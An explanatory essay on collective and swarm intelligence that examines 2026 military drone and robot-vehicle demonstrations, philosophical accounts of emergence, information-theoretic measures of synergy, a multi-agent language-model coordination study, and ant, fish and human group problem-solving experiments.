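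The team used groups of two to six real robots, together with simulations. The rate at which the robots pulled out sticks at first grew faster than the number of robots, but in larger groups it grew more slowly than that number. Counting the possible pairs of robots roughly explains this. Two robots form one pair, while four form six. As long as most robots give up before help arrives, the number of successful meetings depends on the number of possible pairs, so doubling the group can raise its output several times over. Once there are enough robots for help to arrive quickly, another robot adds little.

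In the basic version of the experiment, the robots sent each other no messages and all followed the same fixed routine. Their superlinear output shows that they interacted, since one robot's lift was wasted without another's. Neither the robots nor the group needed to understand the task to achieve this. The same interaction could also stop the work. When there were no more robots than sticks, robots that never let go could each end up holding a different stick, with none free to help.

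Superlinear scaling doesn't prove that a group's members interact. With the voting rule and the three receivers, the group's result can jump when its size passes a threshold, although the members don't influence each other. The scaling also depends on what the engineer chooses to count. The robots' output might well have grown linearly if it had been measured in "sticks lifted halfway". A sublinear curve doesn't prove that the members fail to cooperate either, since even ten drones that coordinate perfectly will run out of ground to cover if the field is small.

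### The drone demonstrations of 2026

Armed forces often use the word "swarm" for many machines under one operator. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, recommends treating a swarm as a collection of software and hardware that lets a single operator control several platforms. It makes sense for an army to want this, since even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it unless it follows a preset path, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. But RUSI's description would also cover a hundred drones that each search their own square, as long as one person could launch them all.

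The same article describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, whose behaviour is closer to that of a swarm. Each drone's wing colour shows its place in a queue. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red one's target. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead of it, it may jump the queue and take its followers with it. The drones may not do this reliably, but the description specifies how one drone responds to another's actions, which is the kind of detail to look for in accounts of other demonstrations.

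**Searching a sector.** The nearest real case to the hundred drones is a three-week British Army experiment on Salisbury Plain in 2026. Soldiers from Australia, Britain and the United States took part under AUKUS, their defence partnership. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026), the drone operator Kai Smith says they used "a pretty simple AI software". Operators launched up to six drones at a time, software divided the sector between them, and the drones scanned it and sent back images.

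Once each drone has its part of the sector, the total area scanned is just the sum of what each drone scans. Each drone's task depends on the others if they work out the boundaries among themselves and redraw them when one has to land, but not if a computer on the ground draws the boundaries before take-off. Smith's description fits both cases. The British Army considers the instant sharing of data between the three countries' swarms the experiment's biggest achievement. However, the Australian Department of Defence says the partners exchanged data through a shared command hub, so the main recipients may have been people. Neither account describes a drone changing course because of something another drone had found.

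On a farm in Maryland, the American software company Auterion demonstrated five small quadcopters attacking a tank with chalk payloads, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Russian-language outlet RTVI. The drones rose and formed a V. The operator pointed out the tank, about 200 metres away, and assigned each drone its own part to hit. The drones then flew to the tank by themselves and hit its side one after another.

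The operator had divided up the target. On this account, the number of hits meets all of Wimsatt's conditions. Two drones could have traded places, four drones would have scored four hits, and two operators with separate groups could have done the same. The V and the staggered arrival may have required some interaction, because drones in formation have to avoid collisions. But drones can also hold a formation by each following its own planned path and clock, and RTVI's summary gives no details about this.

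Auterion's own publications describe a similar division of labour. *How Auterion's Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC* (Kirkendall, 2025) reports on a US Army exercise in Hawaii, involving 20 drones in all, in which soldiers flew a swarm against four light vehicles. An operator marked the vehicles on a screen, and the drones flew to them and carried out the simulated attack "without further operator input". In January 2026, at a military range in Florida, one operator used three drones with live warheads to destroy three targets. According to the press release (Auterion, 2026), this was the first demonstration of its kind by a company. The release also states that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation and the final approach, and kept the drones out of each other's way.

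Deconfliction is the best evidence of interaction in Auterion's accounts, though *Introducing Nemyx* also lists communication between drones as a feature. The accounts don't show that this communication affected the result, as they would if, for instance, a drone had switched to another's target after that drone failed. Three drones can hit three targets with little coordination beyond staying apart. The accounts also come from the company that sells the software. The RTVI summary mentions an earlier test, apparently the same one, and adds that the targets were inflatable models of tanks, a detail missing from the press release.

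On 15 October 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested four driverless ground vehicles at Fort Knox in Kentucky. OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* is based on an article the US Army published a week after the test. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* is based on a DARPA blog post, so both reports rely on organisations involved in the test. Tom's Hardware says European allies requested it, while OKdiario says the US military's European Command did.

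According to OKdiario, the test began with a simulated warning from satellite images, and an operator assigned the mission to the vehicles. One drove ahead while the others waited. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target and stopped for orders. Two more vehicles moved up to cover it, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 275 metres away. The last vehicle came forward as the leader reached the top of the hill.

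This demonstration looks the most like teamwork of those in 2026. A vehicle that provides cover is useful only if there is another one to protect, so the group's ability to advance safely is not the sum of what each vehicle can do alone. But as with the three receivers, the coordination could have come from outside the group. OKdiario does not explain what made the covering vehicles move. They may have responded to the leader's detection, followed a plan written in advance, or received an order from the operator. The leader, at least, stopped and waited for a person. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser to DARPA, described the movement, detection and tracking as autonomous, but a single vehicle could have all three abilities. RACER, the programme behind the test, set out to develop such single-vehicle abilities. DARPA (2022) gave its goal as enabling unmanned vehicles to cross rough terrain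 at least as fast and efficiently as human drivers.

The British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) announced that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight unmanned aircraft. Two industrial teams, one from Saab-owned BlueBear and the other led by Applied Intuition, tested competing systems in realistic conditions. In a parliamentary answer reported by Forces News, the armed forces minister said the project's first phase ended in April 2026. The question was about land drones, but the test bed consists of aircraft. Dstl says only that the same technology could also apply to ground vehicles or boats.

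Dstl describes these as the UK's first demonstrations of "collective control" at a high level of technical readiness. "Collective control" could mean that the aircraft control themselves collectively or that one person controls them as a group. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon, quoted in the announcement, defines "true swarms" as groups of robots "commanded as collaborative groups", which leaves both readings open. The announcement omits what information the aircraft exchanged, how they responded to it, how many operators they needed and how well they performed. The eight aircraft may have interacted a great deal, or each may have carried out its own part of a plan.

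The Army could test this with the equipment it already has. It could repeat the same search with one, two, four and eight aircraft and plot the output against the number of aircraft. It could then repeat the eight-aircraft search with the radio links between aircraft switched off, keeping only their links to the operator. If they found just as much in the same time, they were only working in parallel on that task.

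## What it means for a property to be emergent

If the Army's eight aircraft found less with their radio links switched off, interaction would have helped the search, and many people would call its contribution emergent. They might mean that it surprised them, that nobody could have worked it out without running the swarm, or that the swarm had a power that did not come from the aircraft and their interactions. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

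### Surprise, simulation and new causal powers

The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, starts with a minimal notion, nominal emergence, in which a whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have. For example, a circle has a shape, but the points on it do not. Almost everything is emergent by this standard. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, points out that file cabinets and decks of cards would qualify, and concludes that people who use the word "emergence" must mean something more.

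Some people who call a property emergent mean that it is surprising. A termite mound may astonish a visitor who has seen only single termites, but it would not astonish an entomologist, so the surprise depends on the observer. In a 1990 note attached to his paper, Chalmers accepted this and called emergence a psychological property. He defines "weak emergence" as a phenomenon that is unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. Bedau uses the same term for something that does not depend on anyone's expectations.

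In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a property of a whole weakly emergent if it follows from the rules that the parts obey and the conditions they encounter, but can be derived only by simulation. He explains that simulating a system means applying its rules step by step, so looking twice as far ahead takes about twice as much work. Many systems allow a shortcut. For example, the minute hand of a clock returns to the same position every hour, so in a thousand hours and ten minutes it will point where it will point ten minutes from now.

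His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. Three living cells in a row flip between horizontal and vertical for ever, so their state after a million steps is easy to predict. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino spreads irregularly across the grid and throws off smaller patterns that travel away from it. The only known way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it, which showed that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

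Bedau argues that weak emergence does not depend on human ignorance. Even a being with perfect knowledge and enormous speed would have to simulate the system step by step, because no shorter derivation exists. This makes weak emergence objective but hard to establish in a particular case, since people who simulate a system have usually shown only that they know of no shortcut.

A strongly emergent property would give the whole causal powers that its parts and their interactions do not determine. Chalmers says that nobody could deduce the facts about a strongly emergent phenomenon from the facts about the parts, even in principle. According to *Emergent Properties*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strong emergence conflicts with physicalism, the view that fundamental physical phenomena determine everything else in nature. Weak emergence is compatible with physicalism.

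Chalmers believes consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence, because a complete physical description of a brain would not reveal what it is like to see red. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and argues that it plays no part in current science. He also cites the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's objection that if the parts already cause everything that happens to them, the whole has nothing left to cause.

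### Which kind of emergence swarms have

When a flock turns away from a hawk, each bird turns because its neighbours do, and they turn because of theirs. The turn may look like strong emergence because the whole flock seems to make each bird turn, but Bedau accepts that a whole can affect its parts, as long as it does so through the parts in this way. The flock would be strongly emergent only if a bird sometimes turned in a way that its neighbours, its surroundings and its own nervous system did not explain. The rules of alignment, distance and attraction do not require such turns.

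The case is clearer for artificial swarms, because engineers write the rules. When simulated wasps built realistic nests, the simulation contained only the wasps' rules, the grid and the partly built nest, so these were enough to produce the result. Real robots often behave differently from simulated ones, and an engineer then looks for causes that the model left out, such as slipping wheels, late messages or a gust of wind. She can measure each of these and add it to the model. If she attributed the difference to an irreducible power of the swarm, she would have nothing to measure or repair.

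An engineer may claim that a swarm searches faster than separate drones would, or that it keeps working after losing a third of its members. These claims are about what the members do under given conditions, and a test can confirm or refute them without settling whether strong emergence exists. Chalmers's argument about consciousness does not change this, because a swarm does not need to feel anything to search faster.

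Only some properties of swarms are weakly emergent. In the model of house-hunting bees, a formula gives the strength of the stop signal at which a tie between two equal sites breaks. The formula can be used without tracking individual bees, so this property is not weakly emergent in the model. The formula does not give the minute at which a real swarm will reach its quorum, or which of two identical boxes it will choose if they have equal support. These depend on which bees happen to meet, and the obvious way to derive them is to go through the meetings one at a time. A designer of a robot swarm can calculate the right setting if she has a formula, but otherwise she has to try out many settings in simulation or in flight.

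### Unpredictable but orderly

Beni and Wang treated the unpredictable production of order as the mark of an intelligent swarm. They distinguished five kinds of unpredictability and did not count the statistical kind, which comes from chance, as a source of swarm intelligence. Beni later called a system unpredictable if someone who knew its complete state and workings still could not compute its future state before the system reached it. This is close to Bedau's requirement that no derivation be shorter than a simulation.

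Beni also proposed a stricter definition, based on computation. The members must be mobile and act in no fixed order. Together they must be capable of universal computation, meaning they could run any program a computer can, and every member must be unable to predict the group's computation.

If a thousand people in a square toss coins to decide where to step, nobody can predict where everyone will stand at noon. But this unpredictability comes only from chance, and the crowd produces no order, so it fails Beni's test.

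The same crowd is a problem for Bedau. He treats each chance event as an outside condition, so someone with a list of all the coin tosses could derive the crowd's arrangement, but apparently only by going through the tosses step by step. That seems to make even a random crowd weakly emergent. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that a weakly emergent state must also be compressible, meaning that it can be described much more briefly than by listing what every part is doing. A flock flying north meets this condition because one heading describes a thousand birds, but nothing much shorter than a list of positions describes the random crowd. Beni's definition also excludes the crowd, by requiring order.

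The other system is a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Take four numbers in a row. Each comparison looks at two places and swaps the numbers there if the larger one comes first:

| Places compared | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

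If a different person made each comparison and saw only those two numbers, nobody in the group could predict the final row. Yet before any numbers go in, an outsider can prove that the row will end up in order. After the first two comparisons, the smaller number of each pair is in place 1 or 3. The third comparison puts the smallest number in place 1, the fourth puts the largest in place 4, and the fifth orders the two in the middle. The network produces order, but it too fails Beni's test, because the order is predictable and the network can do nothing except sort.

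The condition that no member can predict the group's computation excludes very little. Both systems meet it, as does almost any group whose members see only a small part of what is going on. Requiring universal computation, however, excludes too much, since nobody has shown that a bee swarm could run every program. Conway proved that the Game of Life can, because its travelling patterns can serve as signals in logic circuits. But its cells stay in place and all change at once, so it also fails to meet Beni's definition.

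It is also odd to make unpredictability a condition of intelligence. If mathematicians found a short cut for predicting everything a rescue swarm would do, the swarm would no longer count as intelligent, even though it would find just as many survivors as before. Whether unpredictability would make the swarm hard to control is a separate question.

### Information that no member has

Beni's condition about what members can predict is either met or not met. Information theory can measure how much each member's state reveals about an outcome and how much the members' states reveal together.

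The unit is the bit, the information that someone gains by learning the result of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between a source X and a target Y, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a way to divide up the information that several sources carry about one target, called partial information decomposition. For two sources it reads:

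```
I(X1, X2; Y) = redundant + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergistic
I(X1; Y)     = redundant + unique to X1
I(X2; Y)     = redundant + unique to X2
```

Redundant information is available from either source separately, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. The three quantities on the left can be estimated from data, but the right side has four unknowns, so the calculation needs one more equation. A common choice sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y).

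Many staircases have one lamp and two switches, one at the top and one at the bottom. Suppose the lamp is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they are in the same position. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, the lamp is on half the time, and someone who can't see it lacks one bit of information. Looking at one switch doesn't help, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off, but someone who looks at both can work out whether it is on.

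Two identical sensors monitor a cold store that is equally likely to be above or below freezing, and both always report correctly which it is. Either sensor provides the full bit of information, so the other adds nothing.

| Bits of information about the target | Two switches | Two identical sensors |
|---|---|---|
| From one source alone | 0 | 1 |
| From both sources | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant | 0 | 1 |
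| Unique to either source | 0 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 1 | 0 |

The switches carry one bit of pure synergy and the sensors one bit of pure redundancy.

To apply this to a group that changes over time, researchers often use a simpler score known as the practical criterion. They choose a quantity V that describes the whole group, such as its average position, and ask how well its present value predicts its next one. From this they subtract what each member's present state predicts about the next value of V:

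```
score = I(V now; V next) − [ I(X1 now; V next) + ... + I(Xn now; V next) ]
```

A positive score means that the whole predicts its own future better than its parts do when their separate predictions are added together, which is evidence of synergy. A negative score does not rule synergy out, because redundancy lowers the score. Suppose that ten identical sensors report whether the cold store is above or below freezing, and that this does not change from one hour to the next. Their shared reading predicts one bit of its own future. Each sensor predicts that same bit, so the formula subtracts it ten times, giving a score of 1 − 10 = −9.

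Redundancy can hide synergy. Suppose three robots all store whether their base has recalled them, and each also holds a private bit, a 0 or a 1. The private bits keep changing at random, but the number of 1s among them always stays odd or always stays even. V consists of the recall order and this parity, both of which persist and are equally likely to take either value. V therefore predicts two bits of its own future. Each robot alone can predict only the recall bit, so the score subtracts that bit three times, giving 2 − 3 = −1, even though the parity is one bit of synergy.

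### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of language-model agents playing a number game. Each of ten agents guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After every round, the agents learn only whether their total was too high or too low. They cannot communicate, do not see each other's guesses and do not know the size of the group.

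Agents that all reason alike get stuck. If the target is 247 and all ten guess 25, the total is 250, which is too high. If all ten then guess 24, the total is 240, which is too low, and they can alternate between the two forever. They succeed if, for instance, seven guess 25 and three guess 24. Groups of people solve the game reliably by settling into different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. All the prompts recommended starting by halving the remaining range.

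- In the plain condition, the agents received only the instructions for the game.
- In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who is fond of classical music.
- In the third condition, the agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. One agent wrote that others might choose 4 or 5 and someone else 7 or 8, and so stayed with 6.

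For the practical criterion, V was the group's error, the difference between its total and the target. A second measure, calculated for each pair of agents, was the synergy their current guesses had about their next guesses.

Short, noisy records can show synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which kept the totals the same but removed any stable roles, such as an agent that always guesses low. The other rearranged the guesses over time. Riedl's main text describes shifting each agent's guesses in time, which preserves the agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. The appendix instead describes moving whole blocks of rounds. This keeps all the agents' guesses from the same round together, so it can show that the order of the rounds matters, but it is weaker evidence that the agents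 adjusted to each other.

On the practical criterion, the typical score was above the shuffled baseline in all three conditions, but the effect was faint. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual significance test, which about 5% would pass by chance. Riedl found strong evidence only after combining results from hundreds of groups.

The pairwise measure gave clearer but less consistent results. It showed significant synergy in 37% of the plain groups, 44% of the persona groups and only 18% of the groups with the instruction to think about others. When Riedl repeated the analysis after sorting the guesses into three size classes instead of two, which groups showed synergy depended on the baseline. Only the plain and persona groups did when he corrected for steady trends over time, and only the instructed groups did when he corrected instead for the behaviour of simulated agents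 that halve the range. He considers the second correction stricter because it removes what agents would do without coordination.

A clearer difference was that the guesses of three agents, taken together, predicted the group's next error better than the baseline only in the instructed groups. But the three agents' guesses predicted it no better than the best two agents' guesses alone, and Riedl concludes that most of this information was redundant because the agents had aligned themselves with the same feedback. The agents in the instructed groups also differed from one another most consistently. The instruction thus seems to have produced agents with distinct habits and a common aim, which is not the same as more synergy.

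Still, the instructed groups were not significantly more successful than the others. Across the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups that had both tended to do better. Riedl also tested whether the instruction had improved success by raising synergy, and the result fell just short of significance. In preliminary runs with groups of three to fifteen agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

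Larger models from three other developers showed broadly similar evidence of synergy, but a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to break out of the back-and-forth. All the results come from one game.

Riedl states that the experiment does not try to show that a team is superior to a single agent. The game is poorly suited to showing such an advantage, because a lone player who controlled the whole total could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The agents needed synergy to overcome a difficulty created by working as a group.

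### Whether emergence requires synergy

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. AI researchers now speak of emergence when a language model shows an ability they cannot trace to its components, when a team of agents outperforms each of its members, and when a person and an AI system succeed where each would fail alone. Riedl and Rosas say that without a common criterion, nobody can compare such claims or properly dispute them. Requiring synergy would make it possible to prove a claim of emergence wrong.

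The decomposition also separates redundancy from synergy, which ordinary language does not distinguish. People may call a team integrated because all its members know the whole plan, which is redundancy, or because each holds a different piece of it, which is synergy. Exact copies acting in perfect step can supply only redundancy, so a team's members must differ in their actions or circumstances to produce synergy.

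Synergy is also fragile, because losing one source destroys the whole bit. Someone who can no longer see the upstairs switch learns nothing about the lamp from the one downstairs. If one of the two identical sensors breaks, however, the other still supplies all the information. Riedl and Rosas treat this as a general trade-off, in which synergy lets a given number of parts carry more information and redundancy lets the information survive the loss of a part. They cite experiments in which language models got worse at complex tasks when researchers disabled the components with the most synergy, and declined less when researchers disabled the most redundant ones.

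If a piece of information exists only in the combination of all a swarm's members, the swarm loses it when any one member fails. The three radio receivers that locate a transmitter, for example, can't do so if one breaks. An engineer can fix this by adding a fourth receiver, placed so that any three can still locate the transmitter. The group is then more than the sum of its parts, but has no indispensable member.

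Riedl and Rosas treat synergy as necessary for emergence, but the staircase lamp shows that it is not sufficient. The two switches have a full bit of synergy, but nobody would call them intelligent. The lamp's state is not weakly emergent either, because one short rule, exclusive-or, gives it for any setting of the switches. Chalmers uses exclusive-or as an example of what emergence should *not* cover, since its properties follow so obviously from those of its parts. Riedl also warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought or consciousness.

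Synergy may not even be necessary for emergence. Once a flock has settled into flying one way, each bird's heading reveals the flock's heading, so the birds' headings are redundant. Yet it may take a simulation to find out which way the flock would settle, and many people would call its common heading a textbook case of emergence. Riedl and Rosas could reply that the synergy was there earlier, while the birds were still turning. Their theory allows this reply because it lets researchers choose the parts, target and timescale. They ask researchers to justify these choices and to check whether the result holds under different ones.

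Researchers also disagree about how to measure synergy. Suppose a vault opens only if two guards both turn their keys, and each guard decides by tossing a coin. The vault opens a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about whether it opens is 0.811 bits. Knowing one guard's choice removes 0.311 bits of that uncertainty. One rule sets redundancy at the smaller of the two sources' contributions. Under that rule, the guards have 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, although they decided independently.

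Riedl and Rosas work through the same case with another measure, which defines synergy as the most someone could learn about the vault without learning anything about either guard separately. The most informative clue of this kind is whether the guards did the same thing. The vault is shut if they did different things, and equally likely to be open or shut if they did the same thing. This clue gives 0.311 bits of information about the vault, so the vault has either 0.5 or 0.311 bits of synergy, depending on the measure. According to Riedl and Rosas, many measures agree in practice, but some of the requirements behind them are incompatible, and no measure is best for every purpose.

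The full decomposition can't be calculated for large groups. Two sources give four kinds of information to calculate, three give 18, and five give 7,579, because each possible combination of sources can share information with others. Six give more than 7.8 million, and Riedl and Rosas describe the full decomposition as intractable from that point on. Researchers therefore examine two or three sources at a time, or use summary scores such as the practical criterion.

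These substitutes can miss a great deal of synergy. Suppose each of ten drones holds a random 0 or 1, and the outcome depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. All ten values together determine the outcome, but any nine reveal nothing about it, so testing every pair and every group of three would find no synergy. The practical criterion could detect it if the number of 1s tended to stay odd or stay even over time, but enough redundancy among the drones would push the score below zero. So a researcher who finds no synergy in a large swarm with these methods cannot conclude that there is none.

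## When a group outperforms its members

Riedl's language-model agents showed signs of synergy in the number game, but a lone player could have won the same game easily. An engineer therefore can't tell from synergy whether a group was worth assembling. She has to compare the group's performance with that of its members working apart, which can be scored in several ways.

### Four comparisons

Suppose that three people each answer a long list of yes-or-no questions alone, and then answer a similar list as a group. A researcher could compare the group's score with any of these, which run roughly from the easiest to beat to the hardest:

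1. The average member's score.
2. The best member's score.
3. The score of a majority vote among members who work independently and use the same total resources as the group.
4. The share of questions that at least one of those independent members gets right.

Computer scientists call the last figure pass@n, where n is the number of independent attempts. The table gives all four for two teams whose members make unrelated mistakes:

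| | Members right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time | All three members right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 70% | 70% |
| Best member | 90% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 79% | 78% |
| At least one right | 98% | 97% |

In the first team, the vote does worse than the best member because the two weaker members can outvote her. In the second team, it does better, as the jury theorem predicts. Pass@n is at least as high as the other three scores in any team. Asking a random member, always trusting the best one and taking a vote all select one of the members' answers, so none of these methods can be right when every member is wrong.

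Suppose the first team scores 95% after a discussion. It has beaten its average member, its best member and the vote, but the members may only have worked out who was right about each question. Only a score above 98% would show that the group correctly answered some questions that all three members would have got wrong alone.

Pass@n can be too demanding a standard, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. If eight people guess at random on a question with four options, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them is right, though nobody could tell whose answer it was. A group that falls short of pass@n may still have gained a lot from talking.

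Pass@n is a realistic standard for a search, however, because if eight drones look for a missing walker separately and one finds her, nobody has to work out which drone is right. The British Army would get roughly this performance from its eight aircraft with the links between them switched off.

### Ants and people with the same puzzle

A group often can't be compared with its members because they face such different problems. No task suits both a neuron and a brain, for instance. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* (2025) explains that animals make better subjects. A lone ant carrying a small piece of food home and a team of ants carrying a large insect may both have to get through the same kind of narrow passage.

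In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) used a puzzle that they could build at any size. The solver had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The obvious first move, pushing the long end of the T through the first slit, is wrong, and so are most of the obvious moves after it.

The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) describes the set-up used by the institute's own team. Longhorn crazy ants attempted the task alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. People attempted it alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. The ants mistook the load for food, and the people pulled on handles that measured their force. In some trials, the researchers forbade groups of people to speak or gesture and had them wear surgical masks and sunglasses, so that they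 could communicate only by pulling, which is also the ants' main way of communicating in this task.

The writer Marco Giancotti summarises the results on his blog, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*. His figures for people count only solutions that took fewer than 13 attempts:

| Solver | Share that solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
| Single ants | Very few |
| About 7 ants | About half |
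| About 80 ants | All, given enough tries |
| Single people | About 60% |
| Groups of people who could not talk | About 17% |
| Groups of people who could talk | About 75% |

Large groups of ants did much better than single ants, while people who could not talk did worse in groups than alone. People still outperformed ants on average, and Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a big group of ants. Accounts differ slightly on the groups that could talk: the paper, in a passage Giancotti quotes, reports that they marginally outperformed individuals, while the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that they did as well as their average member and worse than their best.

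The ants' improvement does not require any ant to understand the maze. In the simulation Dreyer and colleagues used, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls whichever way the load is already moving. In a small group a single newcomer can change the load's direction, but in a large one many followers keep it on course. This fits other experiments on the same behaviour, reported in *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025), in which groups of two to four ants moved a hinged load erratically. According to the paper, the ants influence each other through the load, and this influence grows in proportion to the size of the group.

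When a large group runs into a wall, it therefore slides along the wall until it reaches an opening, while a small group jitters and gets trapped in dead ends. The direction of travel works as a short-term memory. No ant has to remember which way the load was going, because the combined pull of the others preserves it. But Feinerman told CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, that while collective motion carries a load past rocks, individual ants who know the way have to free it from dead ends.

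The large ant groups clearly beat the average ant, but it is less clear that they beat eighty ants working separately. If a lone ant solved its small puzzle only 3% of the time, the chance that at least one of eighty would solve it (pass@80) would be 1 − 0.97⁸⁰, or about 91%. But one ant's success with a small load would not bring the large load home, so pass@80 leaves out part of what the colony gains by working together.

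The people who could not talk failed even the easiest comparison. Force measurements showed that the first few people to pull set the direction, much as if they had voted, and the rest quickly complied. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people who cannot debate push for the option they expect others to choose, even if they privately prefer another. The group then tries the obvious moves first, and this puzzle was designed so that those moves were wrong.

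In August 2026 Popular Science reported on a follow-up in which Feinerman's laboratory varied the difficulty of the maze. The team matched the weight of each load to the number of ants, so that larger groups would not win by strength alone. *Mravenci potvrdili rčení víc hlav víc ví*, on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that the loads were shaped like the letters I, T and H. Groups of nearly every size did about equally well on the easiest puzzle. Medium-sized groups began to outperform small ones with the T, and only the largest groups had a substantial advantage with the H. Feinerman points out that someone could solve the easy mazes by tilting and shaking them until the load fell out, so success on those is little evidence of intelligence.

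### Hard choices and faint gradients

Ants choosing a nest also gain more from the group when the task is hard. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult but not when it is easy*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) gave colonies and isolated workers of *Temnothorax* ants a choice between two nests. These ants prefer dark nests, and the researchers varied how much the two nests differed in brightness. Colonies picked the darker nest more often than isolated ants did when the difference was small, but isolated ants did better when it was large.

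Recruitment explains both results. It turns a slight early lead for the darker nest into a clear majority, but it also amplifies early accidents, as it did on the two-branched bridge. If the first few scouts happen to accept the brighter of two very different nests, they can lead the colony to choose it, a mistake that a lone ant would rarely make after seeing both.

The colonies beat their average member on the hard choices, but by the jury theorem a vote among independent ants might have done as well. The colonies did worse than even a single ant on the easy choices, so they must also have done worse than such a vote. Groups may still decide faster. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (Chan, Weinberg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that lone ants took longer than colonies to settle on a nest.

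A shoal of fish can have information that its members barely have. In *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups*, Berdahl, Torney and colleagues (2013) projected a shifting pattern of light and dark onto a shallow tank of golden shiners, small fish that prefer shade, and measured how well they stayed in the dark areas. Single fish hardly followed the direction in which the light faded, but shoals did, and larger shoals followed it better.

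Each fish swims more slowly in darker water and stays close to its neighbours. If the right side of a shoal is in darker water, the fish there slow down while those on the left keep up their speed. The fish on the left are drawn towards their slower neighbours, so the shoal turns right, into the shade. No fish needs to know which way the light fades, because the difference in brightness across the shoal determines which way the group turns.

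If single fish have almost no information about the direction of the shade, a vote among them would yield very little. The shoal therefore passes the third comparison, although the evidence for this is how the shoal finds shade, not a staged vote. Pass@n is harder to apply, since if enough fish swim separately, one of them will always be in the shade by luck, which does not help the rest. Crazy ants carrying food also use their numbers to sense further than one ant could, but Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues call this extension of their range moderate in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*.

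The animal experiment closest to a pass@n comparison used common marmosets, which are small monkeys. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* tested captive marmosets on a series of problems, either alone or in a group, and compared the real groups with "virtual groups" made by pooling the scores of animals tested alone. Marmosets in real groups solved more problems, and solved them faster.

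Members of the real groups kept trying for longer, especially after a companion had solved a complex task, so the groups may not have combined information. Being in a group made each animal try harder. This benefit would not carry over to machines that always keep working on a task.

### Language models at equal cost

Software agents are easier to test than animals because a researcher can run the same agent many times and count exactly what each run costs. *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, a preprint by He, Cai and colleagues (2026), uses this to build what it calls the equal-budget ladder. A group reaches level 1 if it outperforms a single agent, level 2 if it also outperforms a majority vote of equal cost, and level 3 if it also exceeds pass@n at equal cost. The ladder doesn't compare the group with its best member, since all members run the same model.

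They measure cost in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model writes. Suppose that one independent agent writes 2,000 tokens on average and a group of four writes 12,400 while it discusses the question. The group has spent as much as 6.2 independent agents, so He and colleagues compare it with 6.2 agents instead of four. The formula for pass@n is:

```
T(n) = 1 − average over all questions of (1 − p)^n
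```

Here *p* is the probability that one independent agent answers a given question correctly. It varies from question to question, which makes a large difference. If agents are right 90% of the time on half of a test's questions and 10% of the time on the other half, one agent scores 50%. A vote among five also scores 50%, because it gets nearly all of the easy questions right and nearly all of the hard ones wrong. But at least one of the five is right on 70% of the questions.

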